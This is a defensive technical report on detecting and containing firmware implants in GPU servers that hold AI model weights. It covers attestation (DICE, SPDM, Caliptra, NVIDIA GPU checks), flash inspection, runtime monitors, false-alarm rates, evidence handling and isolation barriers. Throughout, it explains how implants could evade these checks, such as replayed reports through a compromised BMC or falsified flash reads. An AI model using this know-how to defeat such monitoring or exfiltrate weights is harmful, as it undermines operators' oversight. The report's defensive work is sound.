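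In the three-stage example, the malicious stage 2 would receive a different secret from the one the genuine stage 2 receives. It couldn't calculate the genuine secret because stage 1 has already made its own secret inaccessible. The malicious code could still sign reports, but the certificate for its signing key would show that the stage is not the expected one.

Google's profile includes configuration in the calculation, along with a value that distinguishes normal operation from debug and recovery modes. The device maker still decides which settings count as configuration, and any setting it leaves out can change without affecting the secret.

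GPU servers already use DICE. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how a BlueField-3 DPU generates new certificates each time it starts and keeps them in volatile memory. These certificates link to one that NVIDIA installs in write-protected memory during production.

### SPDM between components

A verifier outside the server usually can't contact a network card's root of trust directly, so something inside the server has to collect the card's measurements. According to NVIDIA, this is usually the host's BMC. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standardises the exchange, so a BMC can request measurements from different manufacturers' parts in the same way.

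The BMC and the part first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic methods. The BMC then requests the part's certificates, sends a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer, and asks for signed measurements. NVIDIA (2025) lists commands for each of these steps. Many devices return a separate hash for each piece of firmware instead of combining them in one register, which makes it easier to see what changed.

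SPDM could also help with the weakness that Moore's team found on the management bus, where BMCs accepted any part without authenticating it. A BMC could require a valid certificate before it processes a new part's description of itself. But the BMC would still have to process the SPDM messages, and a malicious part could exploit any flaw in the code that handles them.

### Caliptra and other roots of trust

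Some roots of trust, such as Google's Titan, are separate chips on the circuit board. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers build into their own processors, GPUs and DPUs. It began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, and the CHIPS Alliance now maintains it.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* explains why the root of trust is placed inside the processor. An attacker with physical access can defeat the check made by a separate root-of-trust chip by putting a small device between that chip and the flash it checks. This is much harder to do to a circuit inside the processor.

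Caliptra's core is deliberately limited to storing measurements, giving the chip an identity and signing reports. An additional Caliptra subsystem or a root of trust elsewhere on the board handles updates and recovery. A chip that contains Caliptra therefore doesn't necessarily meet all three NIST principles.

The Caliptra core also depends on what the rest of the chip sends it. The CHIPS Alliance's list of threats includes a chip that sends Caliptra manipulated measurements. Caliptra would sign them, and the verifier would receive a validly signed report containing false values. The alliance also notes that a root of trust can attest a setting, including whether debug access is on, only if it controls that setting.

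Because the design is open, outsiders can examine it, as NCC Group (2023) did in a security assessment for Microsoft. OpenPRoT, another open root-of-trust project, also follows the NIST model but is less complete. In its *Firmware Resiliency*, the chapters on protecting the platform and its connected devices still read "TBD".

### How NVIDIA attests a GPU

NVIDIA's GPU attestation follows the steps above. The verifier sends a nonce to the GPU through the driver, and the GPU returns signed measurements the same way. The verifier then needs reference values to compare them with. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference service says the company generates these values with each build of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's flash firmware. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows that they come in signed files, in the same format for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

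NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the individual checks behind a successful result. The verifier confirms that:

- the nonce in the report is the one it sent;
- the certificates for the GPU and the reference files are valid, and NVIDIA has not revoked them;
- the signatures on the report and the reference files are correct;
- the measurements match the reference values.

The result also shows whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debug facilities are enabled. An operator should reject a production GPU with debugging enabled.

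The word "driver" in these results is misleading. In the developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module on the host. According to a reply, the GPU measures its flash firmware, its fuses (permanent settings in the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver program that runs on the host.

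An attacker who alters the host's driver could therefore copy weights while every GPU passes its check. The operator has to verify the driver separately, as part of the host's attestation. Intel describes such an arrangement for confidential computing, in which its service verifies the processor's side and NVIDIA's verifies the GPU.

### Which parts of a GPU server can attest

NVIDIA has extended attestation beyond GPUs to networking devices. Its *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that reference values are available for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 devices. *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes two roots of trust on a BlueField card, one for its Arm cores and network functions and the other for its own BMC.

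NVIDIA's most detailed public description of BMC and UEFI measurement covers the GB200 switch tray, which links GPUs across a rack. In this tray, separate root-of-trust chips measure the firmware of the BMC, UEFI, the NVSwitch chips and a programmable logic chip. Each covers both flash chips that hold its component's firmware, so an implant in the spare copy should also show up in the measurements. The tray is not a GPU server, and an eight-GPU machine such as the DGX B300 may differ.

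| Component | What it can attest | What this probably leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Flash firmware, fuses and firmware loaded by the driver | The driver on the host; some stored settings |
| ConnectX network cards | Firmware, in four stages on the ConnectX-7 | Most settings |
| BlueField-3 DPUs | Firmware for the Arm cores, the network functions and the card's BMC | Files changed in the card's Linux system after start-up |
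| BMC | Firmware image, on the GB200 switch tray | User accounts and stored configuration |
| UEFI and boot programs | UEFI's image, the boot programs and some UEFI settings, on the GB200 switch tray | Other UEFI settings |
| Drives and power supplies | Not on NVIDIA's lists | Everything, unless the part's maker offers attestation |

Leaving out the drives is a serious gap for training data and checkpoints, because the Equation Group's drive implant could survive formatting. The DPU's Linux system is another gap if the measurements end with the boot programs, because malware in its ordinary files would not change any measurement.

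To find which components on a server can't attest, an operator can query its BMC through Redfish for those that can and compare the list with the physical inventory. It is best to do this first on a new server of the same model, because a compromised BMC could omit a component from the list.

### Genuine firmware with known flaws

Attestation can show that firmware is genuine, but not that it is safe. Any UEFI build with the 18-year-old EDK II flaw could have had a valid signature and matched the vendor's reference values.

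NVIDIA's GPU check has the same limit, because the verifier fetches the reference values for the version that the GPU reports, so an outdated version can match its own values and pass. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind a set of reference values, but operators shouldn't rely on it to do so soon after someone finds a flaw. They need to give the verifier their own list of minimum versions and update it whenever a vendor publishes a security fix.

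### Stolen signing keys

An attacker who steals a vendor's firmware-signing key can sign malicious firmware that will pass the signature check on every device that accepts the key. Attestation may still detect the firmware, because its hash will not be among the reference values. This works only if the vendor signs the reference values with a different key and the attacker has not replaced the code that measures the firmware.

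Replacing the stolen key is difficult. Regenscheid notes that a device with an updatable store of public keys can switch to a new key, but the store may be easier to tamper with. A device with permanently fixed keys avoids that risk but needs another way to cope with a theft, such as a spare key.

An attacker who physically extracts a device's own attestation key can make a compromised device look clean. The damage may be limited to that device's reports, but only if the verifier checks which device signed each one. A verifier that accepts any genuine NVIDIA certificate would accept reports signed with a key extracted from a GPU the attacker bought second-hand.

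### Code injected after start-up

The nonce proves that a report is new, but the measurements in it may be old. If a server starts in January and signs a report in June, the report will still describe what the server loaded in January. Synacktiv has injected code into a running operating system from an iLO controller. An attacker who did the same to this server in March would leave the measurements unchanged.

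BMCs restart so rarely that their measurements may be many months old, unless the root of trust reads the flash again for each request. Restarting a component before attesting it gives a current measurement but destroys evidence of any code that existed only in memory. An investigator who suspects a break-in should therefore collect what they can from memory before restarting.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in genuine firmware while it is running could copy that stage's DICE secret. The same code and settings produce the same secret at the next start, so the attacker could keep signing reports as the genuine firmware, even from another machine. Installing fixed firmware changes the code's hash and therefore the secret. Google's DICE profile also allows a counter among the inputs, so the operator can change the secret without waiting for new firmware. In either case, the verifier must also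 stop accepting reports signed with the old key.

To find injected code, the operator needs runtime tools such as Peacock, which monitors UEFI while it runs.

### Settings and missing reference values

A root of trust that measures only the firmware image would miss the start-up file that Moore's team planted in a BMC's configuration. The reference values for the ConnectX-7 in NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* have a similar scope, covering four stages of firmware and a version number for the measurement format.

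Measuring the whole configuration wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because healthy servers have different network addresses, passwords and serial numbers. Their configurations therefore have different hashes, and no vendor can publish a single correct one. An operator can instead export the settings and compare each with an approved list, paying most attention to user accounts, start-up files, boot order and Secure Boot. But the export comes from the BMC, so it is weak evidence if the BMC may be compromised.

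NVIDIA's reference files leave out measurements that differ between machines, such as serial numbers, and NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. This prevents constant false alarms, but a dashboard can easily show ignored measurements as passed. Operators should show them as unchecked and investigate any change in one that is normally constant.

When a vendor publishes no reference values for a component, the operator can record the component's measurements on arrival and look for later changes. An implant already present on arrival would become part of the baseline. Comparing measurements of servers from several shipments reduces this risk, but it wouldn't reveal an implant that a supplier put in all of them.

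A mismatch can result from an update rather than an attack. NVIDIA expects both flash copies of a component's firmware to be identical, but they may differ briefly during an update. NVIDIA's BMC update package for the switch tray also contains firmware for the programmable logic chip, and installing only half of the package can leave the server without a matching set of reference values. An investigator should check the update history and then repeat the attestation.

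### Reports that pass through a suspect BMC

Most of these measurements reach the verifier through the BMC, which may itself be compromised. This is safe if the BMC only carries messages. The root-of-trust chips sign the measurements with keys that the BMC does not have, so a compromised BMC can delay or block a report but can't alter one without invalidating its signature.

*Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021), an early draft for the Open Compute Project, distinguishes this arrangement from one in which the BMC both collects the measurements and judges them. A BMC that does both has to meet the same security standards as a dedicated root of trust. If it doesn't, its report that all components passed is very weak evidence, because an implant could produce the same report.

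Even when the BMC only relays measurements, a mistake by the verifier can cause it to miss an implant. On NVIDIA's switch tray, the command that requests measurements has an optional nonce, and the BMC generates one if the caller omits it. A compromised BMC could then return an old report and its nonce. For BlueField cards, NVIDIA instructs the client to supply a new nonce with each request, and operators should do this everywhere.

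A compromised BMC could also forward the verifier's request to a clean server and return that server's report, which would have the correct nonce and a valid signature. To catch this, the verifier needs a record, made before the server goes into use, of which certificate belongs to which component in which server. The verifier should also treat a missing report as a failure, because an implant's easiest option is to block the report.

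GPU attestation has a similar problem. NVIDIA offers both local software and a remote service for checking the GPU's report. An attacker who controls the host can change the local software to report success. The operator should therefore run the verifier on a separate machine, send the nonce from there, and check the GPU's signed report directly.

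## Inspecting and monitoring servers for implants

Attestation usually does not cover stored settings, most drives, or any code that entered memory after start-up. To find an implant in any of these, an operator has to inspect the server or monitor its behavior. The table starts with the method that relies most on the suspect machine.

| Method | What the operator has to trust | Cost | What it misses |
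|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a component for its version | The firmware under suspicion | Very low, fully automatic | Any implant that reports a false version |
| Read the flash through software | The operating system or BMC that performs the read | Low, mostly automatic | An implant that alters the copy; parts that don't allow reading |
| Read the chip with external equipment | The reader and the reference copy | An outage and a technician for every server | Code that exists only in memory; flash built into a larger chip |
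| Watch behaviour from outside | Switches, log servers or sensors | Continuous, plus staff to investigate alarms | An implant that is dormant or imitates normal use |

Version queries are worth running because they find outdated firmware, and a wrong version is a reason to investigate. But a correct version is almost no evidence that a server is clean, since the iLOBleed implant displayed the expected version number after faking an update.

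### Reading flash through software

*Firmware Biopsy*, by the Google security engineer tweek, describes how the company collected UEFI images from many computers around 2016. The team added Chipsec, Intel's open-source tool for inspecting firmware, to GRR, Google's tool for gathering evidence. GRR could then copy a computer's flash remotely. Copying failed on some older or unsupported hardware, on virtual machines, and on computers without enough space for the image.

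A request to read the firmware passes through the operating system's kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can return a clean image in place of the real one. tweek recommends reading the same firmware in at least two ways. On Intel machines, a program can read it by sending commands to the chipset's flash controller or through a 16-megabyte range of memory addresses that the chipset maps to the flash. The attacker then has to falsify both copies consistently, which is more work but still possible from the kernel.

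BMC flash is harder to read. Supermicro's tools let administrators copy the BMC's image and check it, according to Eclypsium's *Insecure Firmware Updates in Server Management Systems*. But if the BMC performs the copy, an implant there could falsify it. On servers where the ASPEED bridges described earlier are still open, the host could read the BMC's flash without relying on the BMC's software. However, operators shouldn't leave the bridges open for this, because an attacker on the host could use them too.

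HPE doesn't normally let customers read iLO's firmware. In January 2022, Amnpardaz released an open-source scanner that copies the firmware and compares it with a list of genuine versions. Padvish, Amnpardaz's antivirus brand, claims in *What is iLO?* that the scanner detects iLOBleed "and other malware" but gives no test results. The scanner copies the firmware by exploiting old flaws in iLO, so it presumably can't read versions in which HPE has fixed them. Critical Insight advised against running the scanner, partly because it might void the warranty, and suggested contacting HPE instead.

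### Reading the chip directly

A technician can copy the flash chip's contents with an external reader, either by connecting it to the chip's pins or by removing the chip. None of the server's software runs during this process, so an implant in the flash can't falsify the copy. NCC Group's *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* says that pulling a BMC's flash chip and comparing its contents with a known-good copy would easily reveal modified firmware.

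To read the BMC's flash chip externally, a technician normally has to disconnect the server from mains power first, because the BMC would otherwise keep using the chip. Disconnecting the power erases anything in the BMC's RAM. If there is a spare flash chip, the technician has to copy that too, because the BMC may start from it. At one hour per server, 10,000 servers would take 10,000 hours, or roughly five years for one technician. External reading therefore makes more sense for a random sample and for servers that another test has flagged than for every server.

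According to tweek, connecting to a flash chip's pins isn't practical when the flash is inside another component. A complete inspection of a GPU server would also have to cover the GPU board, DPUs, network cards and drives.

### Comparing an image with a known-good one

The simplest check is to compare a hash of the whole flash image with the vendor's, but this almost always fails on a healthy machine. UEFI flash has areas that change in normal use, so tweek found that the images from all machines differed. A BMC's stored settings and logs cause the same problem. A mismatch shows that at least one byte differs, but not whether it belongs to a log entry or an implant.

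The investigator therefore has to split the image into its parts and compare each in a suitable way.

| Part of the image | Normal differences between servers | Suspicious differences |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | None for the same version and model | Any changed byte |
| Settings | Addresses, accounts, chosen options | An unknown account, a start-up command, Secure Boot off |
| Logs | Nearly everything | Missing periods, or events that contradict outside records |
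| Per-machine data | Serial numbers, keys, hardware addresses | Values that don't match the inventory |
| Space between parts | Usually none | Code or data where the vendor's image is empty |

The best reference for the code is the vendor's official image for the same version, downloaded on another machine. tweek lists three further comparisons: an earlier copy from the same computer, a copy from another computer with the same firmware version, and a second copy read by a different method. An earlier copy is particularly useful for checking settings, if someone made it before the break-in.

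Comparing similar machines can reveal problems that inspecting the code alone would miss. On some computers, Google could read a protected region of flash even though the access settings stored in the flash prohibited it. Similar machines with the same firmware version blocked this access. The team traced the discrepancy to a hardware pin that overrides flash protection, which some manufacturers connect to another controller on the board. Google's slides don't report an implant, but a machine with its flash protection switched off is easier to infect and should be examined further.

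Some BMC images are difficult to unpack. Moore's team extracted a complete file system from 168 of 374 firmware files, including at least one from each of 33 of the 40 vendors. HPE's iLO images have no ordinary file system, so an investigator has to analyse them as a single program. Huawei's older BMC images are encrypted with a key that stays in a security chip, and the team found no way to decrypt them offline. If the flash stores the image in the same encrypted form as the download, an investigator could still compare the two, but couldn't easily tell what had changed.

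Vendors say their commercial scanners can do much of this work. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) claims that its platform checks GPUs, BMCs and other parts against more than 15 million known-good firmware hashes, including before and after a customer leases a server. The document doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, or explain how the product reads each component's flash. A buyer can test such claims by making harmless changes to the BMC firmware and settings of a spare server, then checking whether the scanner reports both changes.

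### Peacock's record of UEFI activity

Peacock records what UEFI does as a server starts, rather than what is stored in flash. To do this, Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues add a small driver to the UEFI firmware. Other programs call UEFI's 65 services, such as loading a file or changing a setting, through tables of addresses. The driver replaces these addresses with its own, so every call passes through it. It logs which program made the call, what it requested and the result, and forwards the call unchanged.

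The driver hashes each log entry into a TPM register in the same way as measured boot. After the operating system starts, another program sends the log and the TPM's signed register value to a server. The server rejects any log that doesn't match the value and searches the rest for suspicious activity.

The team tested Peacock with four families of malware from real attacks, and it detected them all.

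| Malware | Activity that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Glupteba | A driver loaded from the boot partition changed UEFI's service tables |
| BlackLotus | A Linux boot program ran on a Windows machine |
| LoJax | An unknown component arranged to run just before the operating system, then searched the disks |
| MosaicRegressor | A component used a stored setting known to mark infected machines |

The team ran these tests in virtual machines and tested only the logging driver on physical hardware, a single Linux laptop. The detection rules also drew on what researchers already knew about each malware family, and an attacker could easily rename the setting used to detect MosaicRegressor. Rules based on behaviour, such as changes to the service tables, are more likely to catch new malware.

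Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues saw no change in how the machines started or responded, but they published no timings. They also gave no false-alarm rate, although the rule that caught Glupteba also flagged legitimate boot programs. They suggest comparing logs across a fleet, which should work well for GPU clusters because identical servers should start in nearly the same way.

Peacock's driver has the same privileges as the malware it is meant to detect. Malware that runs before the driver could interfere with it, and an attacker who controls the operating system could stop the log from being sent. A missing log should therefore raise an alarm. Adding the driver changes the UEFI image, so a server that accepts only the vendor's signed firmware would reject the modified image unless the vendor included the driver. Peacock doesn't monitor the BMC.

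### Chevalier's separate monitor

Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2017), in *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring*, put the monitor on a separate processor with its own memory. Their goal was to protect System Management Mode (SMM), in which Intel and AMD processors pause the operating system and run firmware code that the operating system can't see. On the machines they describe, only SMM code may write to UEFI's flash, so an attacker who takes over SMM can leave a lasting implant.

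When the vendor compiles the firmware, a modified compiler adds instructions that send data to the monitor while the firmware runs. They report the return address at the start and end of each function, and the destination of any call whose target is determined at run time. The monitor keeps its own list of return addresses and checks that each reported call goes to a function of the expected type. It also checks two processor values that an attacker could change to redirect SMM.

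Chevalier and colleagues recreated four attacks based on published flaws, and the monitor detected all four with no false alarms. They simulated the hardware, assuming each message took 128 nanoseconds to send. The busiest SMM code they tested sent 392 messages and took about 52 microseconds, nearly all of it spent on sending. This is below Intel's recommended limit of 150 microseconds for such a pause. The monitor needed about 230 microseconds to check those messages, so it would detect an attack within a millisecond but wouldn't prevent it.

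An attacker could still redirect a call to a wrong function of the right type. This was impossible for 158 of the 228 function types in the tested firmware, because each had only one function. A larger limitation is that the design assumes the firmware was genuine when the machine started, so it detects an attack that might install an implant but does not detect an implant already in the flash.

An operator can't add this monitor to an existing server, because it needs an extra processor and a special connection to the main one. In 2017 the only commercial product the team knew of that monitored SMM was HP Sure Start, made by the company where three of the four authors worked. The design would also need changes to work on a BMC. SMM code runs in short bursts, which gives the slower monitor time to catch up, but a BMC's software runs all the time and could fill the message queue.

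### Power and timing signatures

A processor's power use depends on the instructions it runs, so altered firmware may change it in ways that outside equipment can measure. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, tested this on a small microcontroller. They trained a neural network on 1,600 power recordings of genuine firmware performing encryption, then gave it recordings of altered firmware. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine recordings, the network flagged 93.2% of recordings from firmware with several malicious changes.

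Results for the individual changes varied much more. The network detected almost every recording of an added delay, but only 53% of those in which the firmware changed one bit of the encrypted output. It detected none of the recordings from firmware with a hidden command that nobody used during the test. A dormant BMC implant could go undetected in the same way.

In the hidden-command test, the network scored 0 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Chance would be 0.5, although Thummala and colleagues call 0 chance level. A true 0 would mean that every altered recording looked more normal than every genuine one. The network may therefore have responded partly to something other than the tampering, such as a change in measuring conditions. All the recordings came from one device in one session, so the experiment can't show whether it did.

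Earlier work also used small devices. *Utilization of Impedance Disparity Incurred from Switching Activities* (2023) cites a study that detected a single malicious instruction on an Arduino board from its electromagnetic emissions. A GPU server is far noisier, and its BMC uses a tiny share of the total power. Ordinary power sensors are also too slow. *Towards Malware Detection via CPU Power Consumption* (2018) notes that when power is sampled 100 times a second, a 1-gigahertz processor runs about 10 million cycles between readings. The BMC often collects the server's power readings, so an implant there could falsify them.

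In a timing check, a trusted machine sends a random number to a device, which must use it to calculate a checksum of its own memory within a strict time limit. Altered firmware has to do extra work to produce the right checksum, so it replies late. *PowerAlert* (2017) cites VIPER, a method that checks the firmware of peripherals this way. The trusted machine has to know exactly how fast the genuine device is and make sure that the device can't get help from a faster one, neither of which is easy across a busy management network.

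### BMC logs and network traffic

For BMCs, logs and traffic are more practical to monitor than power use, but there is little published evidence on how often they reveal an implant. An archived 2013 CISA alert warned that few, if any, tools could detect a compromised BMC. CISA (2023) and the US National Security Agency (NSA) tell operators to collect and inspect BMC firmware on a schedule, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. But *Empirical Study on BMC Firmware Vulnerabilities*, by Lee, Park and Shin, still describes research on BMC firmware security as scarce, and NVIDIA says a compromise can be "difficult or even impossible to detect".

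An implant can change or erase the BMC's own log. Critical Insight therefore recommends sending log entries to a central server as they occur. The attacker can't change the copies already sent without also breaking into that server, so it may still have a record of the attacker's first login or the firmware update that installed the implant. Once installed, the implant controls what the BMC sends.

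Records from other machines can show when the BMC's log is incomplete. The host's operating system records its own restarts, the switch records the BMC's connections, and the machine administrators log in through records their sessions. If the switch shows an hour-long connection to a BMC but neither the BMC nor the login machine recorded a session, someone should investigate.

A BMC's traffic is easier to monitor than a host's because a BMC should communicate with only a few machines. Critical Insight recommends blocking all connections from the management network to the internet, and IBM's *IPMI best practices* recommends scanning for IPMI outside the trusted network. Once the firewall blocks these connections, any attempt to make one is a useful alarm. Monitoring the BMC's traffic won't find an implant that only waits for commands or one that sends its data through the host.

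### False alarms in a fleet of 10,000

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when implants are rare. Suppose that 10 servers in a fleet of 10,000 have an implant, and that a test catches 95% of implants but wrongly flags 0.5% of clean servers:

real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.005 ≈ 50

share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 50) ≈ 16%

The operator would have to investigate about 59 servers, and roughly five in six would be clean. Running a second, independent test of the same quality on only the flagged servers would remove nearly all the false alarms.

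| Stage | Implanted servers flagged | Clean servers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| Second test, independent of the first | 9.0 | 0.25 | 97% |
| Second test, with the same errors as the first | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |

The result depends heavily on how common implants are. If only one server had an implant, about 2% of alarms would be real after the first test and 78% after the second. At the rates that Thummala and colleagues measured on their microcontroller, the original fleet would produce about 109 alarms, 9 of them real. No one has published rates for any test of BMC implants, so an operator can't yet do this calculation with real figures.

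Two tests are independent only if an error in one doesn't make the same error more likely in the other. Reading the firmware version and copying the flash through the BMC are not independent tests, because an implant that controls the BMC can falsify both results. They can also share false alarms, since an unrecorded update changes both the version and the image. If two independent tests each miss 5% of implants, an operator who investigates every server that fails either one will miss only 0.25%. If both tests rely on the same controller and miss the same implants, the operator will still miss 5%, or all of them if the attacker designed them to falsify that controller's output.

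An external read of the flash and a record of the BMC's traffic from the switch make a better pair of checks. An implant on the BMC can't falsify the flash read, and it has little control over the traffic record beyond sending no traffic. Reading the UEFI flash in two ways from the same operating system falls in between, because the attacker has to falsify both reads but needs to control only one kernel.

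### Signs worth an alert

None of these signs proves that a server has an implant, but each should be rare enough in a well-run cluster to investigate.

| Sign | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|
| A BMC contacts the internet, another BMC or an unfamiliar machine | A wrong setting for time, updates or log collection |
| Firmware, a start-up file or an account changes without a planned task | An administrator who didn't record the work |
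| Failed BMC logins, or a login from an unusual machine | A monitoring tool with an old password |
| The host starts from a remote disk image, or Secure Boot or the TPM is turned off | Repair or reinstallation |
| The BMC's log has a gap or contradicts outside records | A full log, a wrong clock or a network fault |
| Two copies of the same flash have different code | An update between the two reads, or a reading error |
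| One server's flash protection differs from that of identical servers | A jumper left in place after a repair |

According to the NSA, attackers can use a BMC to disable the TPM and Secure Boot. Either change deserves a quick response even if the server still works normally. Two signs from different sources, such as an unexplained firmware change and a new outgoing connection, are much stronger evidence than two entries in the same BMC's log.

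### What to preserve before touching a suspect server

The investigator should start with the evidence that will disappear first.

1. Leave both the host and the BMC powered on, and do not restart, update or reset anything.
2. Save the records stored elsewhere before they expire, including switch traffic, central logs, attestation reports and maintenance records.
3. Restrict the server's connections at the switch, not with a command to the server, and record the remaining traffic. Before doing so, make sure that a verified checkpoint exists elsewhere, because an implant might react by wiping the disks.
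4. Copy the host's memory. If the vendor provides a way to do it, copy the BMC's memory too, and save its accounts, settings and log. These copies may be incomplete or false if an implant controls the software that makes them.
5. Read the flash through software by every available route, and keep the copies even if they look clean. If the code in a later external copy is different, something on the server probably falsified the first read.
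6. Only then cut the mains and read the flash chips externally, including the spares. Remove and keep any DPU, network card or drive whose firmware the investigator can't read.
7. Hash every copy, record who handled it and when, and work from duplicates.

A copy of the host's memory may contain the model's weights, customers' data and the keys to the storage servers, so the investigator should encrypt the copy and restrict access to it as strictly as access to the model.

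## Limiting what a compromised controller can reach

No inspection or attestation finds every implant, so an operator should also plan for an undetected one already in a server. The barriers in the table limit what such an implant can read, change or send.

| Barrier | What it still prevents | Operational cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate management network | A BMC contacting the attacker or attacking other BMCs | Extra switches, cables and login machines | The BMC uses a port shared with the host |
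| Closed host-to-BMC channels | Malware on the host moving into the BMC | Firmware updates have to go over the management network | The operator closes one channel and misses another |
| IOMMU restrictions | Devices reading host memory by DMA | Slower transfers in some configurations | Devices have permission to reach all of memory |
| Confidential computing | The BMC and the host's software reading weights in use | Some lost speed, harder debugging | Flaws in the processor's protection, physical attacks |
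| Keys released after attestation | An altered server decrypting stored weights | A key service that must always be available | An approved server is compromised later |
| Outbound limits | Copying a large model quickly | Less capacity for legitimate output | Small secrets, or an exit without a limit |

### The management network

An implant in a BMC needs a way to receive commands and send data, and a separate management network can remove the easiest one. In the usual design, each BMC has its own network port, only a few login machines can connect to it, and a firewall blocks all traffic to the internet.

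BMCs on such a network can often still reach one another. Moore recommends a separate virtual network (VLAN) for each device where possible, because an attacker anywhere on the same segment can exploit some flaws without logging in. A network has only about 4,000 VLAN numbers, so a large fleet could run out, but many switches can also block traffic between their own ports.

The main cost is a second set of switches and cables. Another drawback is that if the login machines fail, administrators lose remote control of every server at once.

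A BMC that shares a network port with the host can bypass even a well-guarded management network, because its traffic leaves through the host's network card. Some boards switch to the shared port automatically when the dedicated one has no working cable. Operators should set every BMC to use only its dedicated port and configure the host's switch port to reject the BMC's hardware address. An implant could re-enable the shared port and perhaps imitate the host's address, so the host's network also needs limits on outbound traffic.

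Even with a dedicated port, the BMC remains connected to its own host. Moore notes that both port arrangements include a network link inside the chassis, where no switch or firewall can filter the traffic.

### Channels between the host and the BMC

Moore describes five kinds of connection between a host and its BMC. Three let the host command the BMC, and two let the BMC act on the host. Neither end authenticates the other. Closing the first three protects a clean BMC from a compromised host or a malicious tenant, but does little about an implant already in the BMC.

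Operators can restrict the commands a host sends to its BMC in several ways. Some BMCs can turn off the internal IPMI channel, OpenBMC has an optional filter for these commands, and Lenovo lets an administrator choose the host's privilege level. The drawback is that tools on the host can no longer update the BMC or change its settings.

The usual mistake is to close the IPMI channel but leave the ASPEED bridges or the internal network link open. A BMC update or reset may also restore the old settings. The operator should therefore test every channel from the host, with administrator rights, after each update.

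Access in the opposite direction, from the BMC to the host, is harder to block because an implant that controls the BMC also controls its settings. The UEFI password that NVIDIA mentions as a safeguard for Secure Boot doesn't stop the implant from writing directly to the UEFI flash. Encrypting the host's disk helps more if the key is available only after a normal measured boot. An attacker who boots the host from their own disk image then finds only encrypted data.

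Operators cannot disable some paths. Moore found that BMCs from six vendors pass commands from an ordinary user account to AMD processor registers that control power and temperature limits. An implant could use these registers to slow a server, though nothing suggests that they expose weights.

### IOMMU restrictions

The IOMMU can block a BMC's DMA, but only if the operator configures it strictly. In strict mode, a device can reach only the buffers its driver has assigned to it, and only until the transfer ends. The processor has to update the IOMMU's tables for each transfer, which reduces speed somewhat. Direct transfers between GPUs and network cards may also have to take a longer route through the processor.

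For these reasons, many operators of GPU servers turn the IOMMU off or use pass-through mode, in which devices can reach nearly all of the host's memory. This improves performance but removes most of the protection against a malicious device.

The IOMMU also leaves a gap in protection early in start-up, before the operating system has filled in its tables. Czarny and colleagues read the NotPetya key through an iLO 4 during this gap. Some UEFI firmware can turn the IOMMU on earlier, and operators should enable this option where it exists.

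Moore warns that when a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) maps a customer's memory for use by devices, it may expose that memory to the BMC too. The IOMMU protects only host memory. Two devices behind the same PCIe switch may be able to exchange data without going through the IOMMU, so it doesn't reliably protect the weights in a GPU.

### What GPU confidential computing trusts

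The barriers described so far depend on the host's firmware or operating system, which an implant may control. Confidential computing moves the protection into the processor and the GPU. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's software never has. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

NVIDIA's GPU feature works only with such a virtual machine, so a laboratory that rents bare-metal servers would have to start using virtual machines to benefit from it.

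| Component | Trusted? |
|---|---|
| BMC | No |
| UEFI, the host's operating system and the hypervisor | No |
| Network cards, DPUs and drives | No |
| Main processor and its own security firmware | Yes |
| GPU and its NVIDIA-signed firmware | Yes |
| Operating system, GPU driver and model software inside the virtual machine | Yes |

Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker controls the host's boot firmware, can reach the GPU through the BMC, and can install different firmware on the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential mode blocks every BMC path to customers' data and lets the BMC read only anonymous information about the card's health.

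The design doesn't protect availability, so a BMC can still switch the server off, disconnect a GPU or stop the virtual machine from starting. The trusted software can also have flaws, and an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine through the model's web interface can read the weights without any implant.

### How the weights reach the GPU

By default, the processor blocks the GPU from the virtual machine's private memory. The GPU driver therefore sends data through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary host memory that the GPU can reach:

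1. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on secret session keys.
2. The virtual machine attests the GPU, which runs no programs until this succeeds.
3. The driver encrypts the weights and puts them in the bounce buffer.
4. The GPU copies them, checks that nobody has changed them, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

Results return the same way in reverse. For each message, the sender computes:

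ciphertext, tag = AES-GCM(key; counter; data)

The tag is a short value that lets the receiver detect any change to the ciphertext. Each side keeps a counter and increases it after each message, so the check fails if an attacker resends a recorded message.

A BMC that could read all of the host's memory would find only ciphertext in the bounce buffer and in the virtual machine's private memory. This removes most of the value of the DMA attacks on iLO 4, at least for stealing weights. Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, without a bounce buffer, if the processor, firmware and driver support it.

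Some information still leaks. Gu and colleagues found that an H100's firewall hid nearly all the control registers the host can normally read, but 1,042 fields still returned values. The driver encrypted the content of its commands but not the queue information around them, so an attacker on the host could see when commands ran and might reorder, repeat or drop some. The researchers did not recover weights this way, but they could not inspect the closed-source part of NVIDIA's software that handles most large transfers.

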